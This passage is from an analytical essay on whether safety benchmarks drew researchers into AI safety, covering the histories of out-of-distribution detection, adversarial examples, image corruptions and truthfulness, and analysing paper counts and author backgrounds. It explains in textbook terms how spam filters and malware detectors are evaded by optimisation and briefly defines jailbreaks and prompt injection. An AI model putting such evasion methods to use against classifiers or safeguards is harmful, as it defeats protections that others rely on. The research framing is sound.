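Miyai and colleagues also found that one older branch, in which a detector is trained on a single class to flag everything else, had become inactive. They think one reason was that scores on its usual datasets had reached about 99%. This somewhat supports the attraction account, because Hendrycks and Woodside had warned that a benchmark with no room for improvement does not draw researchers.

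OOD detection is best described as "extended". If most of the people who published early improvements on the baseline had previously worked on novelty detection or open-set recognition, the description should shift towards "renamed". If they came from unrelated topics, the 2016 paper did more than extend an existing field, and the case that it attracted researchers would be stronger.

### Adversarial examples

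In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get a message past a filter by making a few well-chosen changes that left it readable. Suppose a filter gives each word a weight and blocks any message whose weights add up to more than zero. "Prize" counts 2 and "winner" counts 1.5, so a message with both scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting", "agenda", "minutes" and "regards", each of which counts minus 1. The total falls to minus 0.5 and the message gets through, even though it still advertises the prize.

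Biggio and Roli (2017) tell this history at length in *Wild Patterns* because they think newer researchers have forgotten it. A 2006 paper sorted attacks into those on the training data and those on the finished system. NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and a yearly workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli write that the field's start date "is not 2014" and that work on neural networks had been rediscovering well-known phenomena. They belong to the older field and have an interest in showing that it came first, but the dates of workshops and papers are easy to check. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the same order of events, although it relies partly on their account.

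By 2013 the older field had an attack that worked on neural networks. It appears in a conference paper of that year, which its authors put online as a preprint four years later. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, gave as their motive the use of machine learning in "security-sensitive applications" such as spam filtering, malware detection and the detection of network intruders. They described the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for a file x, with high scores meaning "malicious". Starting from a malicious file x₀, the attacker looks for

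x* = argmin g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

The attacker wants the file with the lowest score among those that differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount. A program searches for it by repeatedly changing the file a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, until it can make no further progress within the limit. Biggio and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and then on malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove any. They concluded that attackers could easily evade such detectors.

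Research groups followed an existing framework for scoring classifiers under increasingly strong attacks. The framework provided most of what a benchmark needs, although each group still chose its own data and attacks.

Two papers on image classifiers then made the subject famous. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) describes them as foundational. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) altered photographs of a school bus and a white dog so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network confidently classified both as ostriches. Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) proposed an explanation. The titles, "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", do not mention spam, malware or safety, and they suggest that the motive was to understand networks.

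The mathematical problem changed little. In *Unsolved Problems*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe most current research as assuming an attacker who may alter an input only slightly, which is the 2013 constraint with a particular choice of distance. The reasons for the limit differ. For malware, the distance stands for the attacker's effort and the need to keep the file working, while for photographs the limit keeps the change invisible to people.

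In 2014 the target changed, and the audience changed with it. Toner and Acharya group papers by their citation links, and their robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, although Biggio and Roli cite a decade of earlier research. If the newer researchers seldom cited the spam and malware papers, this method would leave out the older work and make the field look younger than it is.

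Amodei and colleagues did not include adversarial attacks among their five problems in 2016 because their subject was accidents. They listed what a "malicious adversary" can do to a machine learning system as a related topic, alongside privacy and fairness, and expected fruitful overlap. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues put adversarial robustness under the first of the four headings in their roadmap. Their examples of systems at risk were intruder and malware detectors, two of the three applications that Biggio and colleagues had named in 2013. Hendrycks and colleagues may not have been the first to call adversarial robustness a safety problem, since Toner and Acharya report that DeepMind had already counted adversarial inputs among safety problems.

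The best evidence that adversarial robustness was an existing topic renamed as safety research comes from the people who renamed it. In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside sorted their research areas by who already knew about them, and gave adversarial robustness as an example of one "well known in the broader ML community". They wanted to show that safety could attract mainstream researchers, so they had good reason to claim the topic as a success if they believed it was one.

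Adversarial robustness therefore counts as renamed, and the interest that followed the 2014 paper cannot be credited to a safety benchmark. Someone who believes safety benchmarks attracted researchers could still argue that the label changed what researchers did next. Hendrycks and colleagues urged the field to look beyond small, invisible changes and study attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated. If many robustness researchers did so after 2021 and gave safety as their reason, "extended" would better describe the later period. Letters, grant applications or interviews showing that the 2014 and 2015 papers grew out of worries about long-term safety would change the conclusion about the earlier period, though nothing in the papers' titles suggests this.

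### Image corruptions

Research on accidental damage to inputs has a separate history, partly in speech recognition. The noises that Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed into their recordings came from Aurora, a framework that Hirsch and Pearce published in 2000 for evaluating speech recognition in noisy conditions. ImageNet-C applied much the same idea to photographs 19 years later.

Statisticians had also worked on data that change between training and use. Amodei and colleagues describe one of the statisticians' methods, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. Each example gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common the input is in training and p*(x) is how common it is in use. If fog appears in 2% of the training photographs but 6% of the photographs a system will meet, each foggy training photograph counts three times as much. The method helps only if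 the researcher knows roughly what the new data will look like, and it becomes unreliable when they are very different from the training data. It is therefore little use on ImageNet-C, whose rules discourage training on the test corruptions.

The connection to safety was there from the start, but it was loose. *Concrete Problems* illustrates its fifth problem with a speech system that trains on clean speech and fails on noisy speech, and adds that some of the paper's authors had seen this happen. The motive Hendrycks and Dietterich gave in 2019, "safety-critical applications", is an engineering term that fits cars and medical devices as well as advanced AI.

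Earlier researchers had already tested image classifiers on blur. ImageNet-C added a shared dataset, a score and a rule about training, so this case counts as "extended". If one of the earlier studies offered a common test set that other groups used to compare methods, ImageNet-C would look more like a larger version of an existing benchmark, and "renamed" would be more accurate.

### Truthfulness

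Language researchers were scoring factual answers well before TruthfulQA appeared in 2021. In SQuAD, a Stanford dataset from 2016, a system answers questions by picking out the right words from a Wikipedia passage. In FEVER, from 2018, it decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Both test careful reading, whereas TruthfulQA was designed to test whether a model repeats a widely believed falsehood when it answers a question without a passage.

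How new this is depends on what truthfulness means. Hendrycks and Woodside describe truthful AI as usually a mixture of accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the real error rate) and honesty (outputting only what the model holds to be true). Question-answering datasets had measured accuracy for years, and the speech papers that Hendrycks and Gimpel cited were about calibration. Hendrycks and Woodside called honesty "a new area" and expected it to be easy to promote to the machine learning community. But TruthfulQA does not test honesty directly. A model that has learned the superstition about broken mirrors can repeat it honestly, and the answer will still count as false on TruthfulQA.

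The problem TruthfulQA measures got its safety label when the benchmark appeared, so there was no long period in which researchers worked on it under another name. *Concrete Problems* has no section on truthfulness, and its closest example is a language model that confidently outputs offensive text. *Unsolved Problems* appeared in the same year as TruthfulQA and has a section on honest and truthful outputs, which mentions the finding that larger models produce more misconceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues put the topic under monitoring, arguing that people can supervise a model better if its statements reflect what it represents internally. Lin and colleagues had a related worry about deception and misuse.

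Truthfulness is therefore the best candidate for a newly created problem, but this conclusion is less certain than the other three. *Unsolved Problems* also cites work on models that make up information. If that research or fact-checking produced a dataset of popular misconceptions before 2021, truthfulness should be classified as "extended" rather than "newly created".

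## Paper counts: did benchmarked problems grow faster?

If benchmarks attracted researchers, work on a safety problem should have sped up soon after its benchmark appeared, and by more than work on similar problems without one. Paper counts by several groups show that research on adversarial examples grew rapidly in the late 2010s. But interpretability, which had no comparable benchmark, grew over the same years and has since overtaken it at the main conferences. The counts also differ more than tenfold in how much safety research they find, mostly because the groups define it differently.

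### Safety papers at the three large conferences

The most detailed count dates from 2026 and covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper from its title and abstract. The safety class was for work on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Other classes covered truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

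| Year | Safety papers | Papers of every kind | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row has more safety papers than any earlier row, even though it leaves out NeurIPS, which has not yet taken place this year.

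The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, so safety's share grew about 25-fold. The 2019 count was only nine papers, and if the model had wrongly left out nine more that year, the rise would be about 56-fold. A few misread abstracts are much less likely to explain the jump from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024.

*Whose Safety?* separately counted papers from a larger set of conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The 2026 conference count gives 0.7% and 6.1% for the same years. The two counts agree closely, so the pattern probably doesn't come from one model's quirks. But both teams relied on language models and a fairly narrow idea of safety, so they could share the same mistakes.

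Both counts cover only papers accepted at conferences. According to the 2026 count, much safety research appears instead as workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. Someone who wrote blog posts about misalignment in 2019 and published the same kind of work at ICLR in 2025 would look like a newcomer to safety research.

The model also read only titles and abstracts, so the count cannot distinguish new research from existing research described in new terms, and therefore cannot confirm or rule out the relabeling explanation.

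Interpretability is the largest subfield over the whole period, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which teaches models to do what people want, is second with 457. Adversarial robustness has 298 papers, and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, has 286. Safeguards have 199, and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, has 164. Some topics that safety organisations often discuss have very few papers. Control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, has nine.

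Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. After 2022, interpretability gained at least twice as many papers as adversarial robustness. The conferences accepted 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, and at most 52 of them were about interpretability, since it was the smaller of the two subfields then. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were also about interpretability, at least 596 of its 657 papers came in 2023 or later. Adversarial robustness had 298 papers across all eight years.

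### Broader counts and broader definitions

The 2026 conference count is of little use for tracking research on OOD detection, image corruptions or truthfulness. It puts truthfulness papers in the same class as papers on reliability and explainability. None of its 17 safety subfields covers OOD detection or corrupted images, so the model presumably put most papers on those topics in the reliability and explainability class too. Adversarial robustness has its own subfield, but the safety class still leaves out most research on it.

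The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at six leading computer vision and machine learning venues over three years. The machine learning venues published almost as many of these as the computer vision venues, which suggests nearly 200. The 2026 count has 66 safety papers on all subjects for 2019 to 2021, so at most about a third of those nearly 200 papers can have counted as safety research, although the years and venues do not match exactly. About 74% of the adversarial papers at the machine learning venues dealt with defences, so papers that only describe attacks do not explain the gap.

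Toner and Acharya, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had used a more inclusive method four years earlier. They started from a map of scientific papers grouped into clusters by citation links. They found 42 clusters that were mostly AI papers and in which at least 5% of papers contained terms such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" (which matches any ending) or "reward learning". They read 20 to 30 titles from each and cut the list to 13, because some clusters were about spelling correction or health records. They then read titles and abstracts from a random sample of papers in each remaining cluster and dropped any cluster where less than 40% looked relevant to safety.

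Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. Three of them, with 6,154 papers, concerned robustness. The largest had 4,406 papers and was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The 2026 conference count includes 105 safety papers of all kinds for 2020 to 2022. The gap is partly due to coverage, since Toner and Acharya included preprints and papers from any venue, over more years. But they also counted all research on adversarial examples as safety research, whether or not its authors saw it that way.

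The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including work on robustness, explainability and bias. Staff at CSET labelled a sample of articles by this definition, and ETO combined keyword rules and similar shortcuts to label many more. ETO then trained a classifier on those labels and ran it over the English-language AI articles in its database.

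ETO found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, with 312% growth over the period and an especially large jump in 2023. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with 315% growth and the same 2% share. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all.

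These three windows don't form a consistent series. American organisations had authors on 30% of the 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. The next window drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the American total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. ETO presumably changed its data or its classifier between editions, and some of the apparent growth in other countries could come from the same change.

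ETO tells annotators that articles that present benchmark gains as critical evidence of their value are "less likely to meet this definition". This rule makes it harder to count articles like Ana's 2018 paper, whose main result was a four-point gain over the softmax baseline. So ETO could miss some of the people a benchmark attracted, even though it counts robustness as a safety topic.

The other feature could exaggerate growth. ETO used publication year as one of the clues for labelling its training articles. If a recent date made an article more likely to get the safety label, the classifier may have learned to label recent articles as safety research more often, regardless of their content. ETO calls its numbers estimates and does not say how much the year mattered.

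The narrow counts grow much faster than the broad ones because the broad ones include large, older topics that hold down the growth rate of the total. If robustness papers doubled from 200 to 400 while papers on misaligned AI went from 10 to 250, the count of misalignment papers alone would grow 25-fold, but the combined count would grow only about threefold, from 210 to 650.

| Count | What it includes | Papers | Growth |
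|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 conference count | Misalignment and the most advanced systems, at three conferences | 2,328 (2019–2026) | 111-fold, 2019–2026 |
| *Whose Safety?* | Misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, at a wider set of conferences | 2,182 (2020–2025) | 38-fold, 2020–2025 |
| Toner and Acharya | Eight citation clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 15,197 (up to 2021) | Steep in the second half of the 2010s |
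| ETO | Any work on making AI function as intended, in English | About 45,000 (2018–2023) | About fourfold, 2018–2023 |

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for AI safety research from 1995 to June 2025. Of the publications they found, 81.58% came from the last five years. Those publications had 3,971 citations in total across the whole period, while Toner and Acharya reported more than 6,000 for Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples alone. Databases count citations differently, but the comparison suggests that the Scopus search missed much of the robustness literature. If so, the 81.58% mostly reflects how recently researchers adopted the phrase "AI safety".

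### Robustness, interpretability and reward learning

Toner and Acharya used the same method for three topics, so their figures can be compared across topics. Robustness had measurable attacks and defences. Interpretability had no agreed score, and reward learning had no dominant safety benchmark. In reward learning, a system works out its goal from people, for example by watching someone do a task, instead of following a goal written by a programmer.

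| Topic | Papers in clusters | Estimated number relevant | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | About 5,600 | Almost nothing before 2014, slow from 2015, very fast from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | About 4,200 | Fast in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | About 2,500 to 2,900 | Steadier, with more papers in the early 2010s |

The middle column is each cluster's size multiplied by Toner and Acharya's estimate of the share that was relevant. Each estimate could be off by ten percentage points either way. The range for reward learning is wide because they published two different estimates for two of its clusters.

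The number of robustness papers grew fastest, as the attraction account predicts. However, adversarial robustness became a safety topic only later, as the previous section showed, so a safety benchmark cannot have caused rapid growth in 2017. The two famous papers on image classifiers had appeared two or three years earlier. Anyone could check whether an altered photograph fooled a network, and researchers could compare defences by how often they failed. This gives some support to the idea that researchers are drawn to problems they can measure, although the safety label played little part.

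Interpretability counts against the idea that benchmarked problems grew faster. By 2021 it had roughly three quarters as many relevant papers as robustness, and it had also grown quickly in the second half of the 2010s. The most cited paper in its clusters, Zeiler and Fergus's "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2014), introduced a technique for seeing what the layers of an image classifier respond to. Researchers used and extended the technique without a common score to compete on.

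Robustness and interpretability research also both study neural networks, which became far more popular during those years. That popularity may have driven the growth of both fields, since researchers who wanted to work on neural networks would have had reasons to choose either one, with or without a benchmark. The steadier growth of reward learning fits this explanation. Toner and Acharya suggest that interest in robotics, where much of the reward learning research took place, was steadier than interest in deep learning. Two of the three most cited works in the reward learning clusters date from 2000 and 2004, long before deep learning became popular.

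Interpretability grew from almost nothing to thousands of papers without a benchmark, and at the conferences in 2023 it overtook a subfield in which researchers had been comparing scores for a decade. Both facts make it harder to credit benchmarks for similar growth elsewhere. However, the counts can't rule out that interpretability would have grown even faster with a benchmark.

Toner and Acharya's search terms for robustness included "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift", because researchers use that phrase in many areas of machine learning. Their robustness figures therefore mostly cover attacks, and research on unfamiliar or corrupted inputs may sit in clusters they never examined. This choice partly explains their finding that adversarial examples dominate robustness research. It also means that their best evidence for fast growth concerns the topic with the weakest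 link to a safety benchmark.

They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI, mixing philosophy, popular books and some technical safety work. Its most cited publication was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues had written that paper to turn general worries about AI into problems that machine learning researchers could work on, yet its citations linked it more closely to discussions of superintelligence than to research on robustness. This may be because it covers five different problems and does not belong to any one of them. But if it had become a standard starting point for robustness researchers by 2021, it would probably appear in their clusters.

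### China and Europe

Duan argued that safety benchmarks would give Chinese researchers in particular a career reason to work on safety. Toner and Acharya's country figures seem to support this, as Chinese researchers were more active in robustness, which had benchmarks, than in interpretability. Chinese and American output on robustness both grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, though the United States remained clearly ahead. In interpretability, China lagged much further behind, and Toner and Acharya wrote that Chinese researchers had not taken it up "with the same gusto".

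Reward learning fits Duan's argument less well, since Chinese output there also grew significantly between 2015 and 2019 and reached third place behind the United States and the European Union. The 2021 survey found that most adversarial papers tested their methods on image models, even at machine learning venues. A country with many computer vision researchers would therefore produce many papers on adversarial examples, even without any interest in safety. A proper test of Duan's argument would need to compare China's share of robustness research with its share of computer vision research.

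ETO's country table gives another reason for caution. China's growth of 365% from 2019 to 2024, on 6,772 safety articles, is much lower than India's 1,481%, on 2,327. Germany and the United Kingdom grew 139% and 119%. Growth rates like India's probably reflect a small starting point and an expanding research system more than any particular topic. ETO also found that Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect if safety benchmarks had drawn them in especially strongly. But ETO's rule about benchmark gains may exclude some of the papers Duan had in mind.

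ETO's *Documentation* explains that its database has few Chinese-language articles because Chinese policies have made the data difficult to obtain, and that its statistics use only articles with English titles or abstracts. If Chinese researchers began publishing more of their work in English, this would look like growth in Chinese safety research. Toner and Acharya, whose database included a large Chinese source, searched again with Chinese translations of their terms and found no further clusters.

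The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that one reason may be the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, which includes provisions about people's right to an explanation of how organisations have processed their data. Lawyers dispute whether this right applies to machine learning models, but the possibility of a legal duty could have encouraged Europeans to study how models reach their decisions. If so, the law helped draw researchers to interpretability, as Hendrycks and Woodside hoped benchmarks would draw them to safety.

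The dates fit, but Toner and Acharya offer the privacy law only as a possible reason. The EU also came second in reward learning, where a right to explanation is irrelevant, which weakens the case for it. Perhaps the EU usually comes second in these topics, and China's strength in robustness is the exception that needs explaining. The privacy law would be a better explanation if the EU's lead over other regions in interpretability had grown more after 2016 than its lead in other AI topics.

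### Adversarial examples and OOD detection year by year

Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 roadmap *Unsolved Problems*, kept a list of every arXiv paper he could find on adversarial examples. The list is useful here because it includes papers regardless of what their authors said about safety. On a page last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) mentioned more than 1,000 such papers. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement from a Waseda University research group that has continued it.

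Based on these two points, the list grew by up to 12,700 papers in just under six years, or about 180 a month. The Waseda University group then counted 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 244 a month. If the pace rose steadily from 2019 to that level, it started at about 120 a month and has doubled since. The three conferences accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so research on adversarial examples has probably grown more slowly than the field as a whole.

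Research on adversarial examples seems to have grown gradually, without the sudden rise seen in papers presented as safety research. Safety papers at the three conferences rose 3.7-fold from 2023 to 2024. If the monthly number of adversarial-example papers on arXiv had also risen 3.7-fold at the start of 2024, to 244, and stayed there, it would have been about 66 before 2024, and the list would have gained only about 8,200 papers by September 2025. The actual gain was probably far larger, unless Carlini already had several thousand papers in 2019 or the pace has fallen since 2024.

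The comparison across September 2025 is imperfect because the Waseda group selects papers with a classifier trained on Carlini's list. Its AUROC is 99.8%, but most arXiv papers have nothing to do with the subject, so even a small error rate can add many wrong entries. For example, if 200 of 10,000 papers are relevant and a classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it adds 98 irrelevant papers.

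The subject has also changed. Many of the papers the Waseda group lists for August 2026 deal with language models. Some are about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and others are about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A researcher who started with chatbots could therefore appear on the list without having worked on image classifiers or their benchmarks, and some of the recent rise probably comes from such researchers.

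OOD detection would be the best test of the attraction account, because a safety-minded paper gave it a widely used baseline in 2016, long before chatbots became popular. But the available figures are poor. *GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a new detection method, reports more than 15,000 publications since 2021 that contain the phrase "OOD detection" or its longer form. This count includes papers that mention the subject only once and research that would earlier have been called open-set recognition. A single total also cannot show whether growth began in 2017, soon after the baseline, or in 2021.

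There is weaker evidence that the growth began early. ETO's first edition, with data up to 2022, listed OOD detection among the especially prominent and fast-growing clusters within AI safety. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain that growth. But the other clusters on the list were data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias, and at least explainable machine learning had no dominant benchmark.

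### Benchmarks and papers after ChatGPT

Most of the growth in safety papers came after 2022, and so did most safety benchmarks for language models. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, the number of new benchmarks rose 307% in 2023, fell 18% in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. The 2024 number was still about 3.3 times the 2022 number. Conference papers on safety rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025.

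The benchmarks therefore came about a year before the largest rise in papers, as the attraction account predicts. But the catalogue also links the 2023 jump to that year's release of GPT-4 and the surge of attention to language model safety, so benchmarks and papers could both be responses to the same event. In that case, benchmarks would appear first because researchers can post them at once, and 36% of those in the catalogue exist only as preprints, while conference papers have to wait for reviewers. The one-year lag would exist even if no one had taken up safety research because of a benchmark.

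Most of these benchmarks also seem to have attracted little interest. Only seven of the 195 reached the catalogue's "Popular" tier, and the code repositories of 137 have gone stale. That matches Hendrycks and Woodside's view that most benchmarks fail. If benchmarks caused much of the growth after 2022, a handful of them must have caused nearly all of that share. The subfields that grew only partly support the idea that benchmarks drove the growth. Red-teaming and safeguards are well suited to scoring and together have 485 papers, but interpretability alone has 657.

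Benchmark counts, like paper counts, depend on definitions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks, including tests of privacy and ethics. It stopped adding more when further batches of 10 to 15 showed no new patterns, so the figure was not meant to be a complete count. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) used stricter rules and kept 31 papers on language model safety benchmarks from the period between ChatGPT's release and 1 November 2024. The apparent decline since 2023 could also be partly an artefact, since a catalogue may take a year or two to include recent benchmarks.

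Research on AI ethics is another comparison, because it also attracts public concern. *Whose Safety?* found that ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 but stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers, while safety's share rose about 13-fold. If general concern about AI had been enough to drive safety's growth, ethics should have gained share too. The cause was something more specific to safety, such as the needs of companies that build language models, the money available for safety research or, possibly, the benchmarks.

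The ethics figures also limit what relabeling can explain. If many researchers had simply relabeled their ethics work as safety, the ethics share should have fallen, and it did not. Relabeled papers are more likely to have come from robustness, reliability or ordinary work on language models. Robustness could have supplied many of them, because machine learning venues were publishing dozens of papers a year on adversarial examples by 2021, and the 2026 conference count includes only a small part of those in its safety class.

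## Author backgrounds: newcomers or people already there?

Paper counts don't distinguish someone who has studied robustness for ten years from someone who has just switched from machine translation. To tell them apart, we need to know what they worked on before their first safety paper. The best available evidence comes from the 2026 conference count, which searched its safety papers for ties to the safety community. It found ties in a shrinking share of papers and concluded that most of the growth comes from researchers outside that community. The data support this conclusion, but they don't show that those researchers are new to the problems they work on.

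### Ties to safety organisations

The people who did the count listed safety organisations, fellowships and funders, then searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for those names. A language model checked each match, separating affiliations and acknowledgments from mere mentions, and picked the organisation that seemed to have led the work. A company qualified as leader only if its own authors led the paper, while a fellowship could qualify even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments.

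Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 (56%) had a tie to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%). Nine papers are a poor baseline, since one more or one fewer with a tie would move the 2019 share to 67% or 44%. But the 2026 share is also about half that of 2020 to 2025, when about 445 of roughly 1,320 papers (a third) had a tie. I estimated the 2020 to 2025 figures by subtracting 2019 and 2026 from the totals for the whole period, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers.

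Missed ties cannot account for the drop. The researchers estimate that their count missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure to about 167 papers, or 17.5%. The researchers also could not retrieve the text of 45 papers from that year, but even if all 45 had ties, the share would be only 20%.

Papers without a detected tie to the safety community rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85% of the total increase. Papers with a tie rose from 5 to 150.

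The list is a rough guide to who belongs to the community. It includes Google DeepMind, which had an author on 107 of the papers, more than any other organisation, so a DeepMind researcher with an ordinary machine learning background counts as tied to the community. So does a researcher at Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal that is listed in the count as leading 46 papers. The makers of the count say they were deliberately lax in naming organisations other than companies as leaders.

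An insider can also be mistaken for an outsider. MATS, a fellowship that trains people for safety research, led 48 papers, the most of any organisation. A former MATS fellow who now publishes from a university and does not mention the fellowship would count as an outsider. The result for charitable funders depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, which appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

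The count's safety category excludes most research on out-of-distribution detection, corrupted images and truthfulness, so the analysis provides almost no evidence about who took up those benchmarks.

### Four kinds of author

Authors without a tie to the safety community can have very different histories. The table separates three such groups from safety insiders.

| Group | Record before the first safety paper | How the tie analysis treats them | Did safety gain a mainstream researcher? |
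|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from another topic | Papers on an unrelated problem | Outside, unless a co-author or funder is on the list | Yes, though a benchmark may not be the reason |
| First-time author | None | Outside, unless a listed fellowship or funder supported the work | Probably, but the supervisor may have chosen the topic |
| Continuing under a new name | Papers on the same problem, described differently | Outside, in most cases | No |
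| Safety insider | Work, funding or writing connected with safety organisations | Tied, if the paper mentions the connection | No |

A professor who has been attacking image classifiers since 2015 might write a paper on jailbreaks with a first-year student and a colleague from machine translation. None of the three has a tie to a safety organisation. The professor is continuing earlier work, the student is a first-time author, and the colleague has changed subjects. The tie analysis would count this as one paper from outside the community, as it would if the professor had written it alone.

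First-time authors are the hardest to classify because they have no earlier papers to compare. One student may have picked OOD detection for its clear score, while another may have read about AI risk for years before starting a doctorate. The second is closer to a safety insider, but the search would not show this.

The subfields give a rough idea of how much continuing researchers could have contributed. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of the safety papers in both the 2026 conference count and *Whose Safety?*. If all of their authors had come from the older literature on adversarial examples, a quarter of the safety papers would continue that work. The real share is probably lower, since some of these authors started with chatbots. But other topics have continuing researchers too. For example, someone who was visualising the layers of image classifiers in 2014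 could now be counted under interpretability.

The abstracts give mixed evidence about whether researchers relabeled other work as safety research. *Whose Safety?* dropped 990 of its 3,172 candidate safety papers, mostly or entirely because safety was only a side note. Safety also became more central to the papers as their number grew. If most newcomers had been adding a sentence about safety to unrelated work, it should have become less central. But 37% of the remaining abstracts describe no harm. These papers may come from researchers interested mainly in how networks work, and could count as safety research because interpretability now does.

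Three people known for these topics show how hard it is to sort authors. Hendrycks built two of the benchmarks and was an insider by 2022 at the latest. Carlini listed papers on adversarial examples both before and after he co-wrote the 2021 roadmap, so his main subject seems to have stayed the same while its label changed. A broad count would include Biggio's attacks on malware detectors as safety research, although he presented them as security research.

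None of the three moved to safety because of a benchmark. But people become known in a field mostly by founding or shaping it, so looking at well-known researchers is a poor way to find those a benchmark attracted.

### How many authors come back

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* comes closest to a study of individual authors. They searched papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, only 4,564 (22%) of whom had written two or more of the papers.

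They called an author "pure safety" if the author's papers matched only safety keywords. Of the 9,634 such authors, 1,233 (13%) had at least two papers. Hendrycks and Woodside hoped that benchmarks would draw in people who stayed, but most of these authors appear not to have stayed.

These low figures have several innocent explanations. Safety papers became common only in 2024, so many authors had little time to write a second one, and the data leave out the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings. Some authors probably helped with one experiment on a colleague's paper without choosing safety as a topic. The "pure" category also leaves out some people who came back. For example, an author who writes two papers on jailbreaks moves to the mixed category if the second one mentions fairness.

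Of the 7,264 authors who wrote only on ethics, 1,003 (14%) had two or more papers, almost the same rate as for safety. One might expect a higher rate for safety if its benchmarks were unusually good at keeping people, but safety grew much faster, so its authors had less time on average to write another paper. A fair comparison would give each author the same number of years after their first paper.

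About half of the authors with two or more papers (2,328) matched both sets of keywords. Some may have moved from ethics to safety, but Roytburg and Miller did not order each author's papers by date, so their figures cannot show how many did.

### Where researchers came from

No known study tracks over time the researchers who publish on OOD detection, robustness or truthfulness. The closest studies track researchers in other parts of computer science. They show how easily researchers change subject, and how much the result depends on who is counted as having changed.

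The most relevant study, *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023), analysed 16,979 arXiv papers. It found that half of all first authors in 2023, usually the people who did most of the work, were entering from parts of computer science other than natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Submissions on language models to arXiv's computers and society section also grew 20-fold.

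This influx came just before the largest rise in safety papers. A computer vision researcher who began working on language models in 2023 could easily have published on jailbreaks or alignment training in 2024. That researcher would be new to safety and have no tie to the safety community, but would have been drawn in by language models. This is the best support in the author data for the view that causes other than benchmarks brought people in. Movva and colleagues did not track safety papers separately, though, so the link between this influx and the one into safety is a guess.

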